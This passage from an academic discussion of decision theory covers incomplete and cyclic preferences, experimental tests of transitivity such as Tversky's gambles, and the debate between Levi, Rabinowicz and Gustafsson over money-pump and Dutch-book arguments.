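2. For the same reason, they find a coin toss between the right bet and the lottery at least as good as the lottery.
3. Assume that if two options are each at least as good as a third, an even mixture of them is too. Then a mixture of the two coin tosses is at least as good as the lottery.
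4. Half the time, this mixture gives the student the lottery. The other half, it gives them a bet on a shape picked at random, which wins half the time whichever shape is larger. So its overall chance of winning is 52.5 per cent.
5. The student therefore finds a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 per cent chance, which contradicts their wish to win.

Step 3 assumes convexity, which allows for people who like to hedge. If a student's preferences may be incomplete, the argument fails at step 1, because accepting the coin toss might mean only that the student cannot compare it with the lottery. Someone who regards every probability from 0.45 to 0.55 as permissible could give exactly these answers.

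Students gave at least one range in 41 per cent of rounds. In 43 per cent of those rounds, their answers were inconsistent with complete preferences that satisfy convexity and a weak form of transitivity. Students chose a random mixture of the two bets in 63 per cent of all rounds. Of those rounds, Halevy and colleagues attribute 32 per cent to indifference and 30 per cent to incomplete preferences, while hedging could explain the remaining 38 per cent. They regard the figure for incomplete preferences as a minimum, because someone with incomplete preferences can still give answers that fit a complete ranking.

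One comparison separates indifference from incomparability especially well. Students compared two squares of almost equal area, and two rectangles of almost equal area. They picked the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles. But half of the students valued both bets on the squares at exactly 50 per cent, which suggests indifference, and only 18 per cent did so for the rectangles. The share who gave a range rose from 32 per cent for the squares to 54 per cent for the rectangles. Students could compare the squares from one side of each, but had to combine two sides of each rectangle. Their choices alone would not have shown this difference in how they valued the bets.

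Confusion does not seem to be the main cause of the results, since 63 per cent of the students who did best on a quiz about the rules broke the limits at least once, compared with 73 per cent of all students. But the test deals only with uncertainty about facts. Everyone wanted the prize, so the test cannot show whether people also have gaps in their preferences because their values conflict.

An earlier study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), let people choose between an uncertain bet and a lottery with known odds, or leave the choice to a random device. About half used the device at more than one set of odds. Indifference cannot easily explain this, because someone indifferent at one set of odds should prefer the lottery once its odds improve. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that a later experiment used payment to separate hedging from incomparability.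 About a third of these people would always pay a little to use the device, which suggests that they liked randomising. Half would never pay, which fits incomplete preferences better.

Not all the evidence supports this. Bouacida tried to identify every option people would be willing to choose from each set, as Eliaz and Ok's test requires. Complete and transitive preferences could explain 40 per cent of the observed choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences did not raise that share. Indifference was widespread.

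### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences comes from an experiment the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Someone might choose by the prize when the chances were almost equal and by the chance of winning when they were further apart. Their choices would then form a cycle, like those of the coffee drinker who could taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one.

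Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs of gambles, and had to pick one gamble every time. People did not always choose the same gamble from a pair, so Tversky counted them as preferring the one they chose more than half the time. He tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Some subjects violated it, and Tversky concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences.

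Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that this does not follow. They imagine a student, Jim, who regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity because she teaches in a different building on each of her teaching days, Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always picks the closer meeting place.

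| Day | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

The adviser's ranking is transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up her choices. Levi's theory allows the same pattern, because a person with several permissible rankings may act on a different one each time. If the tenant picked one of her three rankings at random for each choice between flats, her choices would show the same percentages as the adviser's.

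Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a person chooses x over y. If they always act on some transitive ranking, though not always the same one, then

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Suppose someone chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time, and y over z 90 per cent of the time. They must be acting on the ranking x, y, z at least 80 per cent of the time, so they should choose x over z at least that often. If they do so only 70 per cent of the time, they fail this test, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Jim's adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

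When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight subjects, six had percentages that violated it, but only one violation was too large to be explained by chance. They then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets, only two violated the test significantly, and both came from the same person. Simulations suggest that the test would detect choices that did not come from transitive rankings 77 per cent of the time on average.

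Other statisticians have disagreed about Tversky's data even on his own test. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found in 1985 that only one of the violations he reported was statistically significant. In 2005, Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models by a different method and favoured Tversky's conclusion, but they did not include a model in which people switch between transitive rankings.

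Someone can pass the new test without having transitive preferences, as Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge. Another adviser might really prefer the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, but carelessly pick the wrong place a third of the time. Her percentages would match those of Jim's adviser. Jim could tell the two apart by offering all three pairs on the same day. His own adviser would never choose in a cycle, while the careless one would do so on about a third of days if her mistakes were independent.

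Failing the test does not prove that someone has cyclic categorical preferences either. The tenant has no categorical preference among the flats, but her majority rule always produces the same cycle. The left-hand side of the inequality is therefore 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, its highest possible value. She fails because the test assumes that a person acts on one ranking at a time, and she consults all three.

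Forcing people to choose makes the problem worse. If someone is indifferent between three gambles, or cannot compare them, they may choose each gamble in a pair about half the time, and small chance variations can then make their majority choices form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that future experiments let people say they are indifferent.

### Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher

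Preference reversals seem to be another sign of inconsistency. In the standard case, people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but ask more to sell the second bet. If both the choice and the selling price reveal preferences, these people seem to prefer each bet to the other.

Levi explains such reversals by indeterminate values and secondary criteria. Suppose one bet gives a 90 per cent chance of $10, and the other a 20 per cent chance of $50. A person is undecided between two ways of valuing money. On the first, every dollar counts equally. The second is the same up to $10, but $50 is worth only as much as $30 is on the first.

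| | 90% chance of $10 | 20% chance of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value if every dollar counts equally | $9 | $10 |
| Value if $50 counts as $30 | $9 | $6 |

Each bet is better on one of the valuations, so both are admissible. If the person uses security as a secondary criterion, they choose the first bet, because its lowest value is $9 and the second's is $6. When selling, they might instead ask for the highest value that any permissible valuation gives each bet, which is $9 for the first and $10 for the second. They would then choose the first bet and price the second higher without categorically preferring either.

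This explanation works only if the person uses different secondary criteria for choosing and selling. If they also used security as the criterion when selling, they would accept anything above $6 for the second bet, and there would be no reversal. Levi's theory therefore permits reversals, but predicts them only with a further claim about which criterion people use in each task.

Angner accepts that someone who follows Levi's theory can reverse in this way, but argues that the evidence counts against Levi's account of experimental subjects. If he is right, preference reversals are not good evidence that people choose as Levi describes. His criticism does not affect Levi's logical point about choice and categorical preference.

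People may also reverse because different questions draw their attention to different things. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two programmes for a polluted beach, one that would clean it completely for $750,000 a year and another that would clean it partly for $250,000. Of the 104 people who chose between the programmes, 48 per cent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent gave answers that implied they preferred the complete clean-up. The psychologists who ran the study had predicted this because they hypothesised that the more prominent consideration, here pollution, counts for more when people choose.

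Cailloux and Destercke treat such reversals as evidence of incomplete preferences, because they count an attraction as a preference only if it survives irrelevant changes in context. On Levi's definition, the reversal would show an unresolved conflict only if the same person thought it permissible to weigh pollution against cost in either way. The study cannot show this because each person answered only one kind of question.

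### Dislike of choosing, and rules that hide a conflict

Some people may put off a choice because they dislike choosing, even if they know what they prefer. The first headset experiment included sets with only one headset, where deferring could only cost money, but 58 subjects still deferred at one or more of them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these subjects from the analysis, leaving 86 people in the group that could defer. The second experiment had no sets of this kind, so its subjects may include similar people.

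The indecisiveness questionnaire does not show why subjects deferred. Those who deferred had higher scores on average, but the scores measured agreement with statements such as "I delay deciding". Someone who can't compare the headsets might agree, and so might someone who ranks them easily but hates to commit.

Gerasimou points out that people also defer when they find none of the options good enough. A shopper who rejects two insurance policies and stays uninsured may have compared all three options and ranked having no insurance first. This is unlikely to explain the headset results, because subjects who deferred still had to choose a headset from the selected set at the end. Indifference is also an unlikely explanation, because deferring had a cost.

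Incomplete preferences are hardest to identify in a person who has adopted a rule for difficult choices. The tenant might go by her majority rule and never use an "I don't know" option. Of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects who never used that option, 91 per cent explained that they always preferred one gamble to the other, and the tenant might say the same about flats. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that some subjects may have developed such rules, in which case their experiment underestimates how often preferences are incomplete.

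Their design suggests a better question to ask her. They interpret "I don't know" as a request to leave a comparison out when judging what is good for the person. A housing officer could ask the tenant whether to count a move from y to x as an improvement. If she says no because she hasn't decided how much the higher rent matters, she has revealed a conflict that her choices alone would not show.

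## Does an exploited person pass over a better option?

Experiments may show what someone prefers, but not whether those preferences are rational. Defenders of the money-pump argument hope to settle that by pointing to a loss, since Mr. S. pays for a job he could have kept for free. Levi argues in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* that this fails, because someone who foresees the pump and still ends up paying never had the option of keeping the job for free. He contrasts this with losing money on bets that a person accepts all at once.

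### A sure loss from three bets

Suppose two teams, Red and Blue, play a match that may end in a draw. A fan gives each team a 1/2 probability of winning, but gives only 3/4 to the claim that one of them will win. Since the teams can't both win, the probability that one of them wins should be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

Rabinowicz uses these three probabilities to show how a bookmaker can exploit such a person. He assumes that people consider a bet fair if its price equals the prize times their probability of winning it, and that they will buy or sell any fair bet. If the prize is $20, the fan will pay $10 for a bet on Red and $10 for a bet on Blue. The fan will also sell the bookmaker, for $15, a bet that one of the teams wins.

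| Result | Bet on Red, bought for $10 | Bet on Blue, bought for $10 | Bet on either team, sold for $15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wins | +$10 | −$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Blue wins | −$10 | +$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Draw | −$10 | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 |

The fan loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. All three bets are available at the same moment, so the fan could have refused them all in a single decision. Refusing dominates accepting, because it leaves the fan better off on every result. Levi accepted in 2002 that a loss of this kind reveals irrationality.

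The loss also depends on how the fan makes decisions. A fan who adds up the three bets will see the $5 loss and turn down at least one. The bookmaker succeeds only if the fan judges each bet separately. The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested that someone who accepts each bet but would reject the package must be logically confused. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, replies that a package can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. For instance, someone who already has a knife may get more use from a fork than from a second knife, even if a knife alone is more useful than a fork alone.

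### What Mr. S. controls

Mr. S. is in a different position when the department head repeats every offer he refuses. To keep his assistant professorship at $6,000, he would have to refuse an offer at each of three stages. At the first stage he can refuse only the first offer. Levi writes that Mr. S. "can only predict what he will do" about the other two, and Mr. S. predicts that he will accept. So at every stage he is choosing between ending up as an assistant professor on $5,925 and as a full professor on $4,950, and he takes the result he prefers. He never has an option that dominates the one he takes.

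If a refusal ends the offers, by contrast, Mr. S. has a better option, because he can keep his job and his money by turning down the first offer. The later pumps work even on people who foresee the offers, but only because no single choice secures the original job for free. This is also true of the 2020 pump, where Mr. S. would end up with the full professorship if he declined to pay at the first offer.

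Levi has a further reason to exclude later refusals from Mr. S.'s present options. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he argues that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are deciding between. Suppose a woman who prefers tea to coffee is choosing between them, and someone offers her a bet that pays $20 if she chooses tea. She can gain by buying the bet at any price below $20 and choosing tea. If the price she would pay measures how probable she thinks it is that she will choose tea, she must be certain of it. But then coffee is no longer a serious possibility for her, so it isn't an option. This reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving nothing for a theory of rational choice to rule out.

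Backward induction requires Mr. S. to predict his later answers. If Levi is right that people cannot predict a choice while they are making it, Mr. S. cannot also be deciding on those answers now. Rabinowicz had objected that the woman's willingness to bet on tea while choosing tea does not show what she would pay for the bet on its own. Levi answers that if she considers the bet on its own, she is no longer deciding what to drink. But his case against the money pump does not depend on his thesis about prediction. He needs only to assume that Mr. S. cannot now control what he will do later.

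Levi accepts that Mr. S. is worse off because his preferences are cyclic, and compares the fees to a tax. A wine drinker pays duty that a water drinker avoids. She could save money by losing her taste for wine, but the duty doesn't show that her taste is irrational. Levi compares changing one's preferences to escape such a tax with sour grapes, in which someone stops wanting what they can't have. He allows that changing them might sometimes be a good idea, but denies that rationality requires it.

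### Losing money for good reasons

Levi takes the same view of bets that a bookmaker offers at different times. Rabinowicz discusses an example by David Christensen, which we can combine with a worry about brainwashing. A man thinks someone may brainwash him tonight into doubting a claim, A. Let E be the claim that tomorrow he will give A a probability of 1/2 or less. Today he gives E a probability of 1/5. He thinks A would still have a probability of 3/4 if E were true, because his doubts would come from the brainwashing.

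He therefore violates a principle called Reflection. According to this principle, his present probability for A, on the supposition that he will later put it at 1/2 or less, should itself be 1/2 or less. A bookmaker can use this to offer him three bets, each of which he will consider at least fair at the time:

1. Today, he pays $1 for a bet that pays $5 if E is true.
2. Today, he pays $15 for a bet that pays $20 if A is true. If E is false, the bookmaker refunds the $15.
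3. Tomorrow, if E is true, he sells the bookmaker a bet that pays $20 if A is true, for $10.

If E is false, he loses $1 on the bet on E and gets his $15 back. If E is true, he gains $4 on that bet but loses $5 by buying a bet on A for $15 and selling an identical one for $10, so he is $1 poorer either way.

Skyrms pointed out that foresight doesn't protect the man from a persistent bookmaker. Suppose the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever the man does today, and adds 10 cents for each bet he accepts. Refusing today's bets would only cost the man 20 cents, so he accepts them, knowing that he will lose 70 or 80 cents overall. Levi again finds that the man has passed over no better option, because he cannot choose today to refuse tomorrow's offer.

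It seems reasonable to distrust opinions that come from brainwashing. In 2000 Rabinowicz used cases of this kind to question whether a foreseeable loss proves that someone's attitudes are irrational. But he recognised that the man facing brainwashing expects his judgement to get worse, while Mr. S. expects to keep the same preferences at every stage.

Rabinowicz also compared a person at different times to a married couple who own things together but trade separately. Of three things they might own, the wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can charge the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x. Neither has cyclic preferences, and each makes only trades they consider improvements, but together they pay three fees and end up with x again. Rabinowicz thinks that it would be good for the couple to coordinate,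 but that practical rationality does not require either of them to do so. He takes a similar view of one person's choices over time.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, also argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions, and uses this idea to rebut money-pump arguments. According to Gustafsson, Hedden later compared the exploited person to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose rationally but end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that the players fail because they want different things, whereas Mr. S. wants the same things at every stage and knows what he has already done, so he should have no trouble coordinating with himself.

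Gustafsson is right that Mr. S. has no conflict between his earlier and later preferences. If he had refused the first two persistent offers, he would have accepted the third, swapping his assistant professorship for the associate one, minus a fee. He already approves of that swap on the first day, because he prefers the associate professorship. So he is prevented from keeping x by his own preference, which he has throughout.

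### Deciding on all the offers together

Rabinowicz accepts that in his original story Mr. S. has no better option at any stage. But he thinks a small change would make Mr. S.'s case like the fan's. Suppose Mr. S. could decide on the first day how to answer all three offers, and would keep to his decision. Instead, he considers each offer when it arrives, accepts it, and ends up three fees poorer. He could have refused all three in the same sense that the fan could have judged the bets together instead of one by one.

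Levi answered in 2006 that Mr. S. would then be irrational simply because he ignored some of his options, even if none of those he ignored was better. The same criticism applies to the fan. But if their mistake is considering too few options, we can't learn anything about cyclic preferences or inconsistent probabilities from the loss. Rabinowicz notes that arguments from simultaneous bets, which Levi had earlier defended, would then be as worthless as arguments from money pumps.

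Rabinowicz also thinks Levi demands too much. Someone deciding whether to have lunch doesn't consider every combination of lunch with whatever else they might do that day. Rabinowicz suggests two weaker requirements. The options a person considers should cover every possibility. And if some available option dominates one they are considering, they should also consider at least one option that dominates it.

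Mr. S. meets both requirements. "Accept" and "refuse" cover everything he can do about a single offer. Refusing all three offers dominates accepting all three, but he never considers accepting all three as one option. Refusing all three does not dominate accepting the first offer, which he does consider.

If this is right, Mr. S. need not be irrational to decide one offer at a time. Rabinowicz does not claim that Mr. S.'s loss proves his preferences irrational. He concludes only that people who want to decide issues one at a time have a practical reason to avoid cyclic preferences, because acyclic preferences protect them from such losses. Levi calls these losses a tax on making decisions separately, and Rabinowicz agrees with him that paying the tax may be better than giving up a reasonable attitude.

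He thinks this practical reason is stronger for offers spread over time than for simultaneous ones. People often can't commit themselves in advance, so they have to make some decisions separately. The fan has no such excuse, and can lose money only by ignoring bets already available.

Rabinowicz illustrates the difference with an example by Adam Elga. A person thinks the probability of heads could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and judges every bet by its lowest expected value. One bet pays $25 on heads and another pays $25 on tails, and each costs $10. Together they guarantee a profit of $5, but the lowest expected value of each alone is 0.2 × $25 − $10 = −$5.

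If the bookmaker announces both bets and offers them one after the other, the person will take both. After buying the first, they would buy the second to secure the $5, and they can foresee this when deciding on the first. If both offers come at the same time and the person judges each on its own, they refuse both. So a person can do worse with simultaneous offers than with sequential ones.

### Choosing once among the results

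The tenant's case shows how categorical preference bears on this dispute. Suppose a letting agent makes her persistent offers. She starts in flat z, and can swap it for y, then y for x, and then x for z. Each fee again lowers a flat by 0.1 on every ranking. These are the four possible results:

| Ranking | z, with no fees | y minus one fee | x minus two fees | z minus three fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
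| Quiet | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Rent | 1 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Light | 2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Her majority rule leads her to z minus three fees. If the agent then asks her to choose one of the four results once and for all, she should reject z minus three fees, because she categorically prefers z, which is 0.3 higher on every ranking and therefore on every average of them.

The other three results are admissible. Flat x minus two fees is best for quiet, y minus one fee is best for rent, and z is best for light. She can therefore reject z minus three fees without any categorical preference among the three flats, because she only has to compare it with z.

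Mr. S. can reject the corresponding result for the same reason. Rabinowicz points out that x minus three fees is worse than x in one respect and the same in every other, so it is not worth choosing when x is available. This leaves open whether someone with cyclic preferences could rationally choose any of the remaining results.

An exploited person therefore ends up with something categorically worse than what they had. But the tenant's categorical preference for z counts against a choice only if z is one of her options. At every stage of the agent's series, she is in effect choosing between x minus two fees and z minus three fees. The first is better for quiet, and the second is better for rent and light, so she may choose either. All three choices satisfy Levi's rule, even though together they leave her worse off on every ranking.

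### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can avoid such losses by making resolute choices. A resolute person considers all the results they could reach, picks one worth choosing, and carries out a plan that leads to it. A resolute Mr. S. would never plan to end up with x minus three fees.

Mr. S. might plan to accept two offers and stop at the full professorship on $4,950. When he makes the plan, he would still rather have the assistant professorship on $5,925, which the third offer would give him. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen explains how Mr. S. resists that offer by saying that his commitment changes his preferences, so that by the time the offer arrives, he prefers to keep the full professorship.

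Rabinowicz denies that being resolute adds a new option to the story, a single decision that settles everything at the start, because a resolute person still has to carry out the plan at each stage. But he does not think that rationality requires resoluteness, which depends on self-control. People have self-control to different degrees, and it tends to weaken over longer periods. Whether Mr. S.'s choice today is rational depends on his present beliefs and values, including his beliefs about his own self-control. If he expects to abandon a plan, he should take that into account.

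Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, reaches a similar conclusion about a man called George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel considers reasonable. George uses backward induction, so Rabinowicz's persistent offers ruin him. He would be safe if he could choose resolutely, but Sobel regards George's inability to do so as a misfortune rather than a fault.

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness does not answer the money-pump argument, even for people capable of being resolute. He distinguishes six accounts of what happens when someone adopts a plan.

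| After adopting a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|
| The person follows it even if they prefer not to | Acting against an overall preference is irrational |
| The person changes their preferences to fit the plan | They have given up the preferences they wanted to defend |
| The person becomes unable to do anything else | People can still abandon their plans |
| The person forms a second-order preference for being steadfast | Their overall preferences should already include this |
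| The person cares about having kept to the plan | Caring about this for its own sake is irrational |
| The person follows it unless they prefer not to | Mr. S. does prefer not to, and people without a preference may rationally deviate |

McClennen's explanation, as Rabinowicz describes it, fits the second account. Gustafsson's objection to it is convincing. If Mr. S. can protect himself only by ceasing to prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, he has not shown that his original preferences were rational.

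David Gauthier defended the first account by suggesting that a plan may be worth following if it leads to something better than the person would have had without it. Gustafsson replies that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but not to complete it. At the third offer, Mr. S. is choosing between keeping the full professorship and taking a job he prefers, and no longer between having a plan and not having one.

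The fifth account raises the question of whether a person may care about options they no longer have. Mark Machina describes a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Before the toss, she is indifferent between the children, but afterwards she prefers to give the treat to the winner. Gustafsson says she cares about fairness, which is a real difference between the results. He doesn't think that having kept to a plan or avoided a money pump is such a difference. Once Mr. S. has lost the chance to keep his job for free, he should treat that loss like any other loss he can't recover.

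The last account, on which people keep to a plan unless they prefer not to, works much better for the tenant than for Mr. S. Suppose she plans to stay in z. If she reaches the agent's third offer after refusing twice, she must choose between z and y minus one fee. Her majority rule favours y, but she has no categorical preference for it, because z has better light. She can therefore stay in z by using her plan, instead of the majority rule, as her secondary criterion. Gustafsson may be right that it would not be irrational for her to deviate, but neither would it be irrational for her to stay. Mr. S. strictly prefers y minus one fee to x, so he could refuse the third offer only by acting against his preference or changing it.

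### Are the choices or the preferences at fault?

In reply to Levi's main argument, Gustafsson says he is criticising Mr. S.'s preferences, not the first choice. He agrees that the choice seems rational given those preferences, but he objects to the preferences because they are the reason Mr. S. can't make sure of keeping his job for free.

This reply depends on a different idea of what is available. For Levi, an option must be under the person's control now. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the person could follow it intentionally, by making each choice when its time comes. Mr. S. can refuse each of the three offers in turn, so the plan to refuse them all is available even if he predicts that he won't follow it. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational for someone who knows the whole set-up to follow a plan that leads to x minus a fee when refusing every offer would have left x. He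 also proposes that if a series of choices is irrational but each choice in it is rational, the person's beliefs or preferences must be irrational.

But the ban on such plans would also count against the man who fears brainwashing. He could refuse each of the bookmaker's offers when it comes, and he knowingly ends up poorer than if he had refused them. Gustafsson could limit the ban to people whose attitudes stay the same throughout, as Mr. S.'s do. He would then need to explain why a foreseeable loss shows irrationality in those people but not in the man who fears brainwashing.

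He could appeal to how foolish such behaviour looks. Ryan Doody gives the example of someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. Doody suggests that we want to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and that a series of choices seems irrational when the person passed up a chance to hide something unflattering. If so, the fact that someone looks foolish is weak evidence that they have broken a rule of rationality.

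Levi's premises support his claim that Mr. S. does not pass over a better option at any stage. They do not show that Mr. S.'s preferences are rational, because a person with defective preferences can still act on them sensibly at every stage. Gustafsson needs his further principle about plans to show that Mr. S.'s preferences are defective, and Levi has no reason to accept that principle. Without it, the premises support only Rabinowicz's conditional conclusion.

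Even with Gustafsson's principle, we could not tell from the loss which of a person's attitudes is at fault. The tenant loses three fees although her categorical preferences are transitive, because she applies her majority rule to one offer at a time. She could avoid the loss by replacing the rule with a plan, without changing any of her three rankings. Mr. S. has no conflicting rankings like hers, so he must change a preference, act against one, or keep paying.

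## Do preferences between pairs settle a choice among all the options?

If the fault lies in Mr. S.'s preferences, we may not need a series of trades to show it. In 2013 Gustafsson proposed an argument without trades, fees or later offers. The department head puts all three contracts on the desk and tells Mr. S. to take one.

### One choice from three jobs

The argument runs as follows.

1. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate one to the assistant one, and the assistant one to the full one.
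2. He must choose exactly one of the three jobs.
3. Whichever he chooses, he prefers another job that he could have taken instead.
4. It is irrational to choose an option if one prefers another available option.
5. If a set of preferences forces a person to choose irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.
6. Therefore Mr. S.'s preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson calls step 4 the non-dominated choice principle. An option is "dominated" in this sense if the person prefers another available option, even if that other option isn't better in every respect.

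According to Levy, Gustafsson regards the loss of money as a dramatic device that the argument doesn't need. Schick's advice to look ahead and McClennen's advice to stick to a plan cannot help Mr. S. here, because he makes only one choice. Davidson and colleagues had objected to Mr. S.'s preferences on similar grounds before they told the story of the bribes, and Gordon Tullock made the argument in 1964. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson says more cautiously that regretting whichever of the three options one chooses "may be a sign of irrationality in itself."

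The argument doesn't apply to everyone who chooses in a cycle. The tenant has no categorical preference among her three flats, so step 1 is false of her if "prefers" has Levi's sense. Each flat is best on one of her rankings, and she may take any of them. Her majority rule doesn't produce a winner among all three, so she needs another secondary criterion, but none of the flats is categorically worse than another.

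If "prefers" means "would choose from a pair", step 1 is true of her. But step 4 then means that it is irrational for her to take flat x from the three if she would have taken z when only x and z were available, and that claim needs an argument.

### Does a third option change the comparison?

Levy's objection concerns step 3. Mr. S.'s preferences are about pairs of jobs, and step 3 assumes that he keeps each preference when a third job is added. Gustafsson had considered a related objection, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's practice of restricting preference to choices between two options. He replied that we don't need to know which of the three jobs Mr. S. would choose. We can stipulate that he must choose one, and any choice would be wrong. Levy answers that this stipulation guarantees a choice but doesn't establish what Mr. S. prefers when all three jobs are available.

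Levy suggests that Mr. S. could pick at random, or judge the jobs afresh when choosing among all of them. Picking at random would help only if Levy is right about step 3. If the preferences between pairs do carry over to the full set, Mr. S. will prefer another job to the one he picks, however he picks it.

One ground for the assumption is property alpha, by which an option admissible in a set stays admissible when other options are removed. Mr. S. prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, so he may not take the assistant professorship when those are the only two jobs available. By alpha, he may not take it from the three either. The same reasoning excludes the other two jobs, so he has no admissible choice.

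Alpha is compelling when people choose by a single ranking. The tallest pupil in a school must also be the tallest in her class, and the best of three jobs must also be the better one in any pair that includes it. But Mr. S. has no single ranking of the jobs. A defender of acyclicity who supports alpha by assuming that he must have one is assuming the conclusion.

Levy also offers examples in which preferences change with the available options. One is John Broome's traveller Maurice, who makes the same pairwise choices as the person in Gustafsson's example of Rome, home and mountaineering. Maurice can happily choose Rome when all three are available. But his preferences form no cycle once we treat staying home when it is cowardly as a different option from staying home when it isn't, so his case doesn't show that someone with cyclic preferences can choose well.

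Levy accepts this and describes a harder case. Someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The only difference between taking C instead of A and taking C instead of B is which option the person turned down, and rationality requires them to treat the two as equivalent. Their preferences therefore form a cycle. Levy thinks they might still regard taking C instead of *both* A and B as different from taking C instead of either one, and so choose A from the three without preferring C in that setting.

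If turning down only one of the two options gives someone no reason to value C differently, turning down both doesn't seem to either. Levy's original point, that a preference about pairs doesn't by itself entail anything about larger sets, is stronger. He adds that preferences between pairs often fail to carry over to larger sets, so someone would rarely face a choice with no satisfactory answer. Even if he is right, a single possible case would be enough for step 5.

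### Must a cycle unfold over time?

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that Mr. S. cannot have cyclic preferences if he makes only one choice. The job he takes from the three is then the one he most prefers, and any ranking he forms in making that choice is transitive. He could prefer another job to it only if he had shown that preference in an earlier choice, but then the argument again depends on a sequence of choices. Piper concludes that cyclic choice always takes time, and that Schick's and McClennen's replies are still relevant.

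Piper says this reasoning assumes the theory of revealed preference. She rejects that theory, but holds that Davidson and colleagues did not reject it. Yet Davidson and colleagues treated preferences as lasting dispositions, and Mr. S. could have all three dispositions when he walks into the office, before he has chosen anything. The same is true if a preference is a judgement about what one would take from a pair, since someone can make three such judgements without facing any of the pairs.

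Piper also asks how Mr. S. could choose one job while most preferring another. The argument doesn't require him to. Someone with cyclic preferences has no most preferred job, and the claim in step 3 is only that he prefers *some* other job to the one he takes.

Her objection is more convincing as a point about evidence. An observer who sees Mr. S. choose once from all three jobs cannot tell whether his preferences form a cycle, and would have to offer him the jobs in pairs to find out.

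### Runners who win in pairs and lose in threes

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, list three penalties for choosing in a cycle. First, the chooser is exposed to money pumps. Second, the preferences do not extend to larger sets, because none of three options in a cycle is best. Third, other people can manipulate the result by controlling the order of comparison.

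Suppose Mr. S. chooses among the three jobs by comparing two and then comparing the winner with the third. If he starts with the assistant and full professorships, he keeps the assistant one and then drops it for the associate one. The department head can get him to take any of the three by leaving that job out of the first comparison. So his preferences between pairs do not settle which job he will take, even if he relies on them entirely.

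But even transitive preferences between pairs can fail to settle a choice among all the options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit use an example from the statistician Colin Blyth, in which three runners can finish in only three orders.

| Probability | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | A | C |
| 40% | C | A | B |

Suppose three runners, A, B and C, each run a time that doesn't depend on who else is running. In two-runner races, A beats B 65 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time, and B beats C 60 per cent of the time. Someone who wins a fixed prize for backing the winner should therefore back A against either rival, and B against C. In a race among all three, however, C is the most likely to win and A the least, so the bettor should back C, even though C is the worse bet against either rival alone.

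Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that a cycle cannot explain this, because the preferences between pairs follow the ranking A, B, C. The example also violates property alpha, so a sensible chooser can violate alpha under some descriptions of the options.

A defender of Gustafsson's argument can reply that a bet on A changes when another runner joins the race, because its chance of winning falls from 60 per cent against C alone to 25 per cent against both rivals. An assistant professorship at $6,000, by contrast, has the same title and salary however many other jobs are on offer.

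Blyth applied the same probabilities to the pleasure of eating pies. A diner who wants the best chance of picking the tastiest pie on offer takes apple when the alternative is cherry, but switches to cherry when blueberry is added. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that people may aim at whatever they like, but doubt that many diners have this aim. Most would rather eat a delicious pie that is not the best on the tray than a horrible one that is. Mr. S. likewise seems to care more about how good his job is than how it ranks, unless he cares about regret. Someone who dislikes knowing what they turned down may value a job differently when the list of rejected jobs grows.

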